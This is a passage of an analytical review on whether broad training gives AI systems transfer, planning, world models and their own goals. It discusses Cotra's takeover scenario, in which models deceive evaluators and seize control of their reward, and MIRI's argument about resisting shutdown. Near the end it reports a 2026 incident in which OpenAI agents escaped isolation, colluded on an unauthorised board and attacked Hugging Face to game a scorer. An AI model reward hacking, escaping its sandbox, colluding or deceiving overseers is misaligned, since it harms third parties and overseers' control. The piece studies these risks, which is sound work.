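Both copies improved about equally at mathematics, but supervised training damaged several unrelated skills, while RL left them intact or improved them. A likely reason is that RL changes the model less. It makes the model's own successful attempts more common, whereas supervised training pushes the model toward someone else's way of writing. Huan and colleagues did find that RL changed the model's output probabilities less. But on non-reasoning tests, their measure of internal change was 36.9 after RL and 38.2 after supervised training for the two copies in the table, a difference too small to explain such different scores.

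How much of this is transfer? The result for following instructions hardly moved under RL, so there the model only avoided forgetting. And it is hard to believe that mathematics taught the model to plan, when its planning score rose from 10.7 to over 65 with either method. More likely the base model knew a fair amount about planning already, and training taught it to reason before answering or to give its answer in the expected form. Huan and colleagues measure transfer as

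100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics),

which gives the planning test enormous weight, because that score rose sixfold from a very low start. The programming result, from 29.7 to 40.6, is better evidence.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models with RL, using 3,000 problems from each of six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting how a program behaves) and questions about tables. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from another subject. Scores in logic, simulation and tables barely improved unless the models trained on that subject. Within mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

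Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. The base models' data contained plenty of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL could bring these skills out. It contained much less of the other three, which the models had to learn from scratch.

A further test supports them. On AIME 2024, the smaller base model caught up with its RL-trained version once each had 64 attempts per problem, so it could already solve the problems, only less often. On a type of logic puzzle that is rare in pretraining data, the RL-trained models solved puzzles that the base models couldn't. The smaller RL-trained model, which had trained on such puzzles, scored 39.4%, while three comparable models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. Those three had learned to reason at length, but this helped them very little on the puzzles.

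A bigger problem is that both experiments used Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have improved mathematical performance with random or plainly wrong rewards, and that this happens mostly with Qwen models. A higher mathematics score after training on logic puzzles therefore doesn't prove that anything about logic carried over.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports an experiment that partly avoids this problem. Researchers trained one copy of a Llama model on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and another on 20,000 synthetic problems of four different kinds. The copy trained on the synthetic problems did better on mathematics, which neither was trained on in the experiment, despite having less data. It also solved more programming problems when given ten attempts at each. But the two sets differed in origin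 as well as variety, so the synthetic problems may have been better training material for reasons other than their variety.

### More environments for language agents

Developers now also train language models to act in simulated environments, each with its own tools and rules. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a test in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek took a model that had finished supervised training and gave it RL only on artificially generated agent tasks. The tasks were hard enough that an earlier DeepSeek model solved only 12% of them and the best closed models at most 62%. After the training, the model improved substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use. But the benchmarks involve similar work with similar tools, so the result shows transfer from artificial tasks to realistic ones and is little evidence about transfer to a different kind of job.

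*EnvScaler* (2026) reports a similar gain from supervised training alone in generated environments, of 4 to 12 points on average across three benchmarks. Adding RL increased the gain, but small models learned poorer strategies from it that transferred less well to new environments.

The results are weaker when the test environment differs substantially from the training one. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used five environments, including online shopping, household chores and crafting items in Minecraft. Agents trained in one environment usually improved in the others too, but remained well behind agents trained in those environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that the performance of today's language agents often collapses when an environment's rules change.

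*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that the training environments that most improved an agent's performance in other environments gave it rich information about its situation and required complex planning. What the agent has to do in an environment may therefore matter more than how realistic or familiar the environment looks.

Some researchers hope that training on games will improve reasoning in general. *Stratagem* (2026) reports that a model trained on several games did best on six of nine benchmarks, ahead of models trained on a single game. Its largest reported gain was 6.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, or two of the test's 30 problems.

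### Real transfer or wider coverage?

A model can do well on a test because its skills carried over from other tasks, or because its training data covered tasks much like those in the test. The difference matters for limiting what a model can do, because removing the data on a subject may not remove a skill that the model can learn from the rest of its training data.

Results from the leading models look like strong evidence for transfer. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small interactive games without explaining their rules. Humans can solve all of them, but the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with another harness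 that used OpenAI's memory-management features.

A model that could only repeat its training data wouldn't do this. But the score doesn't show how far the skill generalizes beyond the kind of task the model trained on. Once the format was public, a developer could generate thousands of puzzle games for RL, and the AdA results suggest that this training would make a model do very well on similar games. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because the leading companies don't publish their training tasks. The large difference between the two harnesses also suggests that the score doesn't measure the model alone.

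Some people point instead to a common factor in benchmark scores as evidence of broad transfer. Epoch AI's capabilities index reduces many tests to one number per model, which makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Broad transfer would produce this pattern, but so would a richer developer training a bigger model on more data of every kind. The common factor is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

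The exceptions are more informative. Astra, for example, leads in mathematics but not in software engineering. If all skill came from one general ability, the companies' models should rank in much the same order in each subject.

A convincing test has to change more than the surface of the task. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of game-playing agents, notes that success on new levels of a familiar game doesn't establish transfer to new games, where the goal and what each button does may be different. Researchers also need to know what was in the training data, and to compare the system with one that had as much practice on fewer kinds of task. Raventós and colleagues could do all of this because they made every task themselves, but outsiders can't do it for a frontier model.

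The survey describes one experiment with browser games that comes fairly close. Researchers trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to imitate simple rule-based players of two or three games, then tested it on two games it had never played. It completed the opening task in 26 of 30 runs of one game and 24 of 30 runs of the other. The best comparison model did so in 19 and 12.

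## Does general competence require planning and a model of the world?

An agent that wins a game it has never played may be using rules of thumb that happen to carry over from other games, or it may be working out what its moves will lead to. To work that out, it needs a world model, which is information inside the system that lets it predict the effects of actions. People who fear general training expect it to produce agents of this second kind, which could also plan in situations their developers never considered.

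Two theoretical arguments support this expectation. One is that varied tasks favour models that search for a good action while in use. The other is a mathematical proof that any agent able to achieve enough long goals must contain a world model. But neither argument requires the agent to cover many subjects, and researchers have found planning inside networks that play only one game. Task length seems to matter more than the number of subjects.

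### Why varied tasks might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would turn a network into an optimiser, defined as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, behaviour alone can't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for parameters that perform well. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, that network is called a mesa-optimiser.

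"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that finding good behaviour in any environment takes some minimum amount of searching, measured in bits. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Training can do this searching in advance and store the results in the network as rules of thumb, which is enough for tic-tac-toe. Or the network can search when it meets a situation. This has an advantage when most situations are new, because the network only has to solve the one it is in, while training has to prepare for all of them.

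Their toy model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose there are N situations and each needs completely different behaviour. Training can supply T bits in total. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching at run time uses up f(x) of them, and training divides the rest equally among the N situations. Each situation then gets

(T − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second doesn't.

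Suppose T = 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and each situation gets about 1,000 bits from stored rules. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and each gets only 75 bits from stored rules. With 200 situations, the best x is 100, and all of the training goes into making the network search, so it stores no rules.

This depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs different behaviour. That assumption didn't hold in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, where one formula solved every task. Variety pushed those models toward the formula, but applying a formula doesn't involve searching through alternatives, so variety can favour a general procedure without favouring a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that N is vague, since the number of situations in an environment depends on how finely one divides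 it.

### Short programs and human data

Their second argument is that training tends to favour simpler solutions, and a search procedure can be simpler than a long list of answers. Suppose a network has to output a path through a maze. If the path has 10,000 left-or-right turns, listing them takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. A program that can solve any maze can be shorter than that. So if training favours short programs strongly enough, even training on a single maze might produce a general maze solver that uses search.

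Real training doesn't select for the shortest program, however, and some pressures work against search. Penalising slow computation favours models that store answers in advance. Training also changes parameters in small steps, each of which normally has to improve performance. A partial search algorithm may be useless, so training might never produce a complete one.

Memory makes search easier, because a network that can save intermediate results and read them back has more time to compute. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues gave recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, as a simple example. Today's reasoning models have far more of this kind of memory, because they write out long chains of reasoning and read them back before answering. They can also plan in that text, without any search hidden in their parameters. Hubinger and colleagues also observed that developers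 used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which favoured stored rules over search. Reasoning models have shifted that balance somewhat towards running.

Predicting what people will do may also require a model to represent planning, because people plan. The model might then reuse the same machinery for its own decisions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this could happen even when the task isn't about people, as long as people produced the training data. Pretraining on human writing is a clear example. The argument is speculative, and their paper reports no experiments.

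If diverse tasks encourage search, restricting tasks might discourage it. The paper suggests building many narrow AI services, as Drexler favours, that together offer what a general system would. Services that don't need to predict people would also avoid the human-modelling problem. But the maze example and chess both suggest that restriction might not be enough. The strongest chess programs of the time used hand-written search. According to the same paper, if someone managed to train an ordinary RL agent to play well without it, the agent would plausibly have to learn something like that search internally.

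### A proof about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a theorem about an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with some probability P. The agent can always see which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.

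The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far as input and outputs an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer.

Nobody expects an agent to be perfect, so the definition includes a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

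chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The theorem says that the policy of any such agent contains enough information to estimate every P in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

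| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1000 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible success rate. With goals of depth 10, the limit on its error for an estimate of 0.5 is about 0.75, which is useless because such an estimate can't be off by more than 0.5. With goals of depth 1,000, even this poor agent must contain a fairly accurate world model. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01, goals of depth 100 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about them.

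The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a worn lock opens on 70% of attempts. The agent's goal is to try the lock ten times and have it open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action must show which alternative it is pursuing. At k = 6, betting on "more than 6" succeeds about 65% of the time. At k = 7, "at most 7" is the better bet, at about 62%. An optimal agent therefore switches bets between k = 6 and k = 7, so an observer can infer that the lock opens about seven times in ten. More attempts give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every action in every state recovers the whole world model. An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little early or late, so the error grows with δ.

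Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state. An optimal myopic agent could have a world model, but it doesn't need one. If it has to open a door with one of two keys, it only needs to know which key works more often. It would make the same choice whether the keys worked 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probabilities.

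They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth up to 100, the method recovered the probabilities with a mean error of 0.156 for the least experienced agents and 0.032 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked well when their average performance was good.

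However, these agents were built with an explicit world model. The method used only their choices, so recovering the model was a fair test of the method. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in world model would learn one.

### How far the proof extends

Real agents often act partly at random and can't see everything around them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to cover both cases. The new version requires δ to be below one half, since an agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two bets by coin flip and reveal nothing. Its guarantee is a little weaker. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the largest error rises from about 0.053 to 0.079. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough,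 which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at.

The result for partial observation holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and still eventually reach the lock as many times as the goal requires, because nothing penalises it for taking a very long time. Only the first action, its choice of bet, reflects what it knows. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The result also fails if goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the true state of the world. Since a real robot has limited time and is usually trained on sensor readings, the result doesn't settle much about robots.

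Both papers call an agent "general" if it can achieve many goals in one environment. A warehouse robot that could carry out any long sequence of moves in a single building would qualify, although most people would call it narrow. A model that gave one-line answers in a hundred subjects might not qualify. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a single fixed goal, such as winning at chess, because the proof relies on how the agent's choices change when its goal changes.

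Coping with new environments requires a strictly richer world model than achieving many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. For example, an agent might achieve every goal in a building just by knowing that two warning lights come on together. But if someone might rewire the building, the agent needs to know whether one light triggers the other.

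The theorem proves that the information is present, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the agent plans with it. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without planning. But by Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real network could store such a table for long goals. It would need a more compact method, and planning with a world model is an obvious candidate. The argument from short programs therefore usefully supplements the theorem, though it isn't a proof.

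Nor does the theorem show that an agent would have goals of its own, since the goal is always an input from outside.

### Planning in a network that only plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner loses the level. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained with RL on this game alone. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers hadn't given it a search procedure or a component for predicting the effects of its moves.

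The researchers suspected that the network stored a plan square by square. For each square, they trained a very simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the network computes there. The probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted where the agent itself would walk. These probes did far better than ones that used only the picture of the board, so the network was representing its future moves.

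When plotted on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its plans kept improving, though the board hadn't changed.

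A network could represent a plan without using it, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's internal numbers so that they represented the long route as the plan. They then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route, and compared this with how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

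| Where they made the change | Agent walks the long way | After random changes | Agent pushes a box the long way | After random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point in training as these internal plans appeared. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the network plans and that its plans guide its moves.

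It is less clear whether the network that Bush and colleagues studied is a mesa-optimiser in the full sense. It seems to compare routes and reject bad ones, but nobody has found an internal objective that it uses to score them. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. This type of network dates from 2019, so something close to a mesa-optimiser may already have existed then.

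The researchers found similar signs in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. One careless push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, so the game strongly rewards planning, and the network's grid-like structure matched the board.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

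Chess allows a rough test of the remark by Hubinger and colleagues. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, with the search switched off. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move in a single pass, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

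They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. These often involve a sacrifice that only makes sense a few moves later. Then they looked for information about the player's own next move, the one after the opponent's reply:

- **Prediction.** A probe could predict this later move with 92% accuracy. On a copy of the network with random parameters, it managed 15%.
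- **Interference.** The researchers replaced the network's information about the square where the later move would land with information from a slightly altered position. On average, this was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The same treatment of the most sensitive unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37%.
- **Information flow.** One part of the network often carried information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Deleting a single number there, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles.

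The network therefore uses information about future moves to choose its current one, at least in hard tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers multiple sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies a lot with the position.

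*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, and concludes that priors the network learned in training can override its look-ahead when it chooses a move. A developer who finds a planning mechanism in a model therefore can't assume that the mechanism controls everything the model does.

This network also didn't discover look-ahead entirely by itself. It learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela had used the hand-written search, so its training data already contained the results of looking ahead. This shows that training can compress search into a network, but the Sokoban result is stronger evidence that planning appears without anyone supplying it.

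### Breadth or horizon?

Sokoban and chess are about as narrow as tasks get, so training on a single subject doesn't prevent planning. In both games, an early move can decide what is possible much later, and there are far too many positions to memorise. This large number of positions is the variety in the toy model, and it all lies within one subject. If a job presents millions of different situations, restricting a system to that job reduces N much less than it might seem to.

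The theorems support the same conclusion. An agent needs no world model for goals of depth 1 but needs an accurate one for long goals, even in an environment with only 20 states. On this evidence, the horizon of a task matters more than breadth across subjects, although an agent also has to face varied goals or situations. This is an inference, because none of these studies changed horizon and breadth separately. Researchers could test it directly by training two identical networks, one on Sokoban levels that need two pushes and the other on levels that need fifty, and then looking for plans inside both.

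Rewarding a system only for short-term results may not be enough to prevent planning, however. Leela's network learned to match the results of search one position at a time, and it never earned a reward for winning later. It learned to look ahead anyway, because the moves it had to predict came from a program that looked ahead. Pretraining also scores a language model one token at a time, on data from people who plan their arguments and code. Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from chess results, but the similarity is a reason for caution about myopic training as a safety measure.

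Breadth does affect what a system can plan about. The Sokoban network plans about boxes and walls, and it has no information about people or computers that it could use against anyone. A broadly trained model knows a lot about people and computers. Training on fewer subjects may therefore still produce a planner, but its plans can't extend to things it knows nothing about.

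## Would general training give a system goals of its own?

A system's ability to plan doesn't determine what it plans for. The Sokoban network, for example, plans routes for boxes because its training rewarded solved levels. People who fear general training expect it to produce goals nobody chose, such as getting a high score by any means.

No experiment has shown that general training alone gives a system goals of its own. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that RL can teach models to pursue a score in ways their developers didn't intend, and broad knowledge plausibly gives such models more ways to do this. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company while trying to pass a test, and it is still unclear whether they were pursuing anything beyond passing.

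### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, and then to imitate people's actions. After that, Magma trains it with RL on many kinds of tasks, including mathematics, games, programming and business advice. People judge much of its work, and the rest is scored automatically. Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks", and today's training pipeline looks a lot like it.

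She thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- Magma trains the most powerful models it can, and doesn't stop before they could overpower humanity.
- The method keeps working as models and tasks get bigger, until the models can do advanced research on their own.
- Magma takes only basic precautions, mainly training away whatever bad behaviour it notices.

Cotra found the second assumption plausible. She assumed the other two, without claiming they were true, to work out what would happen if no one made special efforts to prevent a takeover.

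Cotra's story begins with training on varied tasks. A model that predicts only newspaper wedding announcements can memorise stock sentences, and a model that needs only fair accuracy on many kinds of text can rely on crude statistics. Neither method gives high accuracy across many kinds of text. She therefore expects Alex to learn how physical objects, causes and people work, and to use this knowledge in new situations. Magma also wants Alex to do scientific work, so it includes tasks that require long and creative plans.

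Next, Alex develops situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is an AI system and how people train, test and use it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could state that it was a language model but couldn't use that fact consistently. Alex would have far more information about its situation, because its training includes human ratings, conversations with people, texts about machine learning, and programming work on systems like itself. Cotra argues that censoring all of this would remove much of Alex's economic value.

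Alex then starts "playing the training game": it tries to look as good as possible to its evaluators and disregards their intentions whenever that earns more reward. Disregarding them can earn more because evaluators make mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding evidence that the Earth orbits the Sun than by reporting it.

A simple calculation shows why penalties may not solve this. Suppose that an honest answer earns 0 in such a case, while a deceptive one earns 1 if nobody notices and −L if somebody does. If p is the chance of getting caught, deception pays on average when

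(1 − p) − pL > 0, or p < 1/(1 + L).

With a penalty of L = 9, deception is the better strategy whenever p, the chance of getting caught, is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers that limit to 1% but doesn't remove it. The best strategy is to estimate p each time and deceive only when it is low enough, which requires situational awareness. Cotra concludes that better evaluators and more tests would change the best strategy but wouldn't make honesty the best one. She believes training would find the best strategy, but acknowledges that this is a separate question.

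Finally, Magma puts huge numbers of copies of Alex to work on research. They soon work too fast for people to follow, so people can reward them only for broad results such as profits. Eventually the copies could get more reward by seizing control of it than by doing what people want. If Magma penalised a failed attempt, the copies might learn to wait for a better opportunity.

These steps depend on breadth to different degrees:

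| Step | How much it depends on breadth |
|---|---|
| Broad understanding | Heavily, because variety is what makes memorising impractical |
| Creative planning | Partly, since networks trained only on Sokoban or chess also look ahead |
| Situational awareness | Heavily, because a chess network has no information about people, computers or its own training |
| Playing the training game | Indirectly, since any flawed reward can teach cheating, but deceiving evaluators on purpose requires knowing about them |
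| Loss of control | Partly, since it also requires people to run many copies with little oversight |

Cotra assumed a single general model, partly for simplicity. She thought developers were more likely to use several specialised models and keep training them during use. Her scenario also leaves out the specialised services Drexler described.

### Does a model come to want its reward?

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that training a model with RL does not necessarily make reward its goal. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour, and that computation may not represent reward at all. A model rewarded for writing working code might therefore develop a strong tendency to write working code without having reward as a goal.

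In her essay, Cotra thought it very plausible that Alex would end up with motives other than reward and, like Ngo, cited human evolution as a precedent. She still expected a takeover, because Alex could satisfy almost any motives better if humans didn't control it.

But this reply only works for motives that concern the wider world or the distant future. Seizing a data centre would not help a system act on a tendency to write working code when asked. Even a desire for reward might not be enough, because Alex's training counts reward only within the current episode, which is one attempt at a task. Alex would then have no reason to pursue a plan that took months, unless episodes were that long or it had come to care about something longer-lasting. Cotra explains in detail why Alex would be able to pursue distant outcomes, but says much less about why it would want to.

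She also argues that good behaviour in training reveals little about a model's goals. Once Alex understood its situation, it would have a reason to please its evaluators whether its goal was to help people, learn about the world or collect reward. Many goals would therefore produce the same behaviour in training, and helping people is only one of them.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised arguments of this kind in 2024. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always fail on new data, because most functions that fit a training set give wrong answers elsewhere. Networks often succeed on new data anyway, so which solutions training favours matters more than how many there are. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that training favours harmless goals. Cotra agrees that the outcome depends on the biases of the training process, and thinks it would be reckless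 to assume they work in humanity's favour.

### What would change Cotra's mind

In the *Appendices* on Cold Takes, the blog that published her essay, Cotra describes evidence that would reassure her. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red. Before training it with rewards for using that ability, for example by approaching red objects, they would correctly predict that it would do something else, such as approach purple objects. She would want to see many such results in different fields.

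She argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a specific way in which training falls short of the highest reward. In her view, someone who understands training that well should be able to predict other shortfalls. This standard is demanding, because a person could be right about one shortfall without being able to predict dozens.

The regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues are a weak example, since with enough training tasks their transformers moved away from the strategy that would have scored best in training. But memorising that many tasks may have been too hard for such small networks, whereas Cotra's test requires an ability the model already has.

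In 2022 she doubted that she could learn much from experiments on existing models, because the models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She compared this to aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether humans would conquer their planet. Models have changed a lot since then, so her reason for discounting experiments is weaker now.

More varied training can sometimes remove an unintended goal. In one experiment discussed in the appendices, an agent was trained to collect a yellow gem in a maze. When researchers later let it choose between gems of another colour and other yellow objects, it went for the yellow objects. Training with gems of many colours would probably have prevented this.

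Cotra doubts that variety would solve the larger problem, because people would still be rewarding the model on every task. She thinks variety could even make things worse. Simple rules of thumb work well on a narrow set of tasks, and a developer might be able to design those tasks so that helpful and honest behaviour always earned the most reward, though she expects this to be difficult. On a varied set with many tricky cases, a model would do better by working out each time how to get the most reward.

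This is her most direct argument that breadth affects a model's goals as well as its abilities. Hubinger and colleagues similarly claim that variety favours searching at run time over storing rules. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with an experiment on how the variety of training tasks affects what a model pursues.

### Does solving hard problems require persistence?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, makes an argument that doesn't depend on reward. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that long tasks in a complicated world keep running into obstacles, so a system that completes them must keep trying and be good at finding ways around obstacles. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour and says it doesn't require humanlike desires.

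The chess engine Stockfish, for example, changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but always plays to win. MIRI expects an equally persistent system in the real world to treat people as obstacles if they try to switch it off or change its goal, because either would make the goal harder to reach.

The chess engine Stockfish is persistent but not dangerous. It has never resisted being closed, because its search covers only chess moves. A broadly trained agent could learn about its operators, the off switch and its own training, so it could plan around them. In this argument, long and difficult tasks make a system persistent, and breadth determines what it can recognise as an obstacle.

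In 2021, Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, whether a system could work out how to achieve a difficult goal without pursuing it, for instance by describing what someone with that goal would do. Yudkowsky replied that most of the danger comes from the search for plans that work, because a plan that could overcome every obstacle to an ambitious goal might be dangerous no matter who carried it out. He has a point, but people can reject a written plan before anything happens, which they can't do with an agent that has already acted. The disagreement is then largely about whether people could understand such a plan well enough to judge it.

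Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, made a more practical objection in 2025. They argued that people won't give a system important powers until it has proved reliable in less important work, so they would notice early if a system pursued goals recklessly. This argument works well for clumsy systems but is less convincing for a system that can detect that it is being tested, because it could behave well until people trusted it.

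### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents provided a real case to argue about. The company was running a test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but it had switched off some of its products' usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

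OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its agents had escaped this isolation. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also investigated, with a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Cotra, who wrote the 2022 essay, had already published a view on how AI systems might go wrong.

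About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that nobody could have solved as instructed, because the flaw they had to use didn't give access to the hidden data. 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

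The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although early reports suggested that they wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. In their written reasoning, they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

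### A score, or something beyond it?

OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Its evidence comes from the models' earlier training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it, and earned reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident.

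This fits both Cotra's view and Turner's. The models may have learned to want a high score, or they may only have picked up a habit of looking for ways around a task because doing so had often earned reward. Either would lead an agent to look for ways to cheat when a task turned out to be impossible.

The findings also support part of MIRI's argument. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and as they spent more time reasoning. The persistence that makes a model useful on difficult work also kept these agents going after they had run out of legitimate options.

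Some behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. Agents repeatedly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. One agreed to end its run early although it had a large budget left, writing: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would normally have no reason to do this.

But this agent also thought it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the answer to its task, so by its own reasoning it had little to lose. Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it thought the risk to its own task was too high. Wijk and colleagues still describe a general tendency among the agents to help one another.

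OpenAI explains the incident without appealing to new goals. It trains its models to work together through an approved tool, and it believes that this training carried over to the unauthorised message board. The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. If OpenAI is right, this is the kind of transfer that worries critics of general training, because cooperation that was useful in training became harmful in another setting. Repeating the training without the collaboration tasks would be a good test of this explanation, but neither report describes such a test.

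The evidence suggests that the agents had learned to cheat and to cooperate, and combined the two. It doesn't show that they wanted power or survival for their own sake, and several accepted an early end to their runs. But besides cutting corners on individual tasks, hundreds of them worked for days on shared ways to cheat, and continued after the agents who had started the work were gone.

They also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, so the others can't be excused on the grounds that nothing suggested they should stop.

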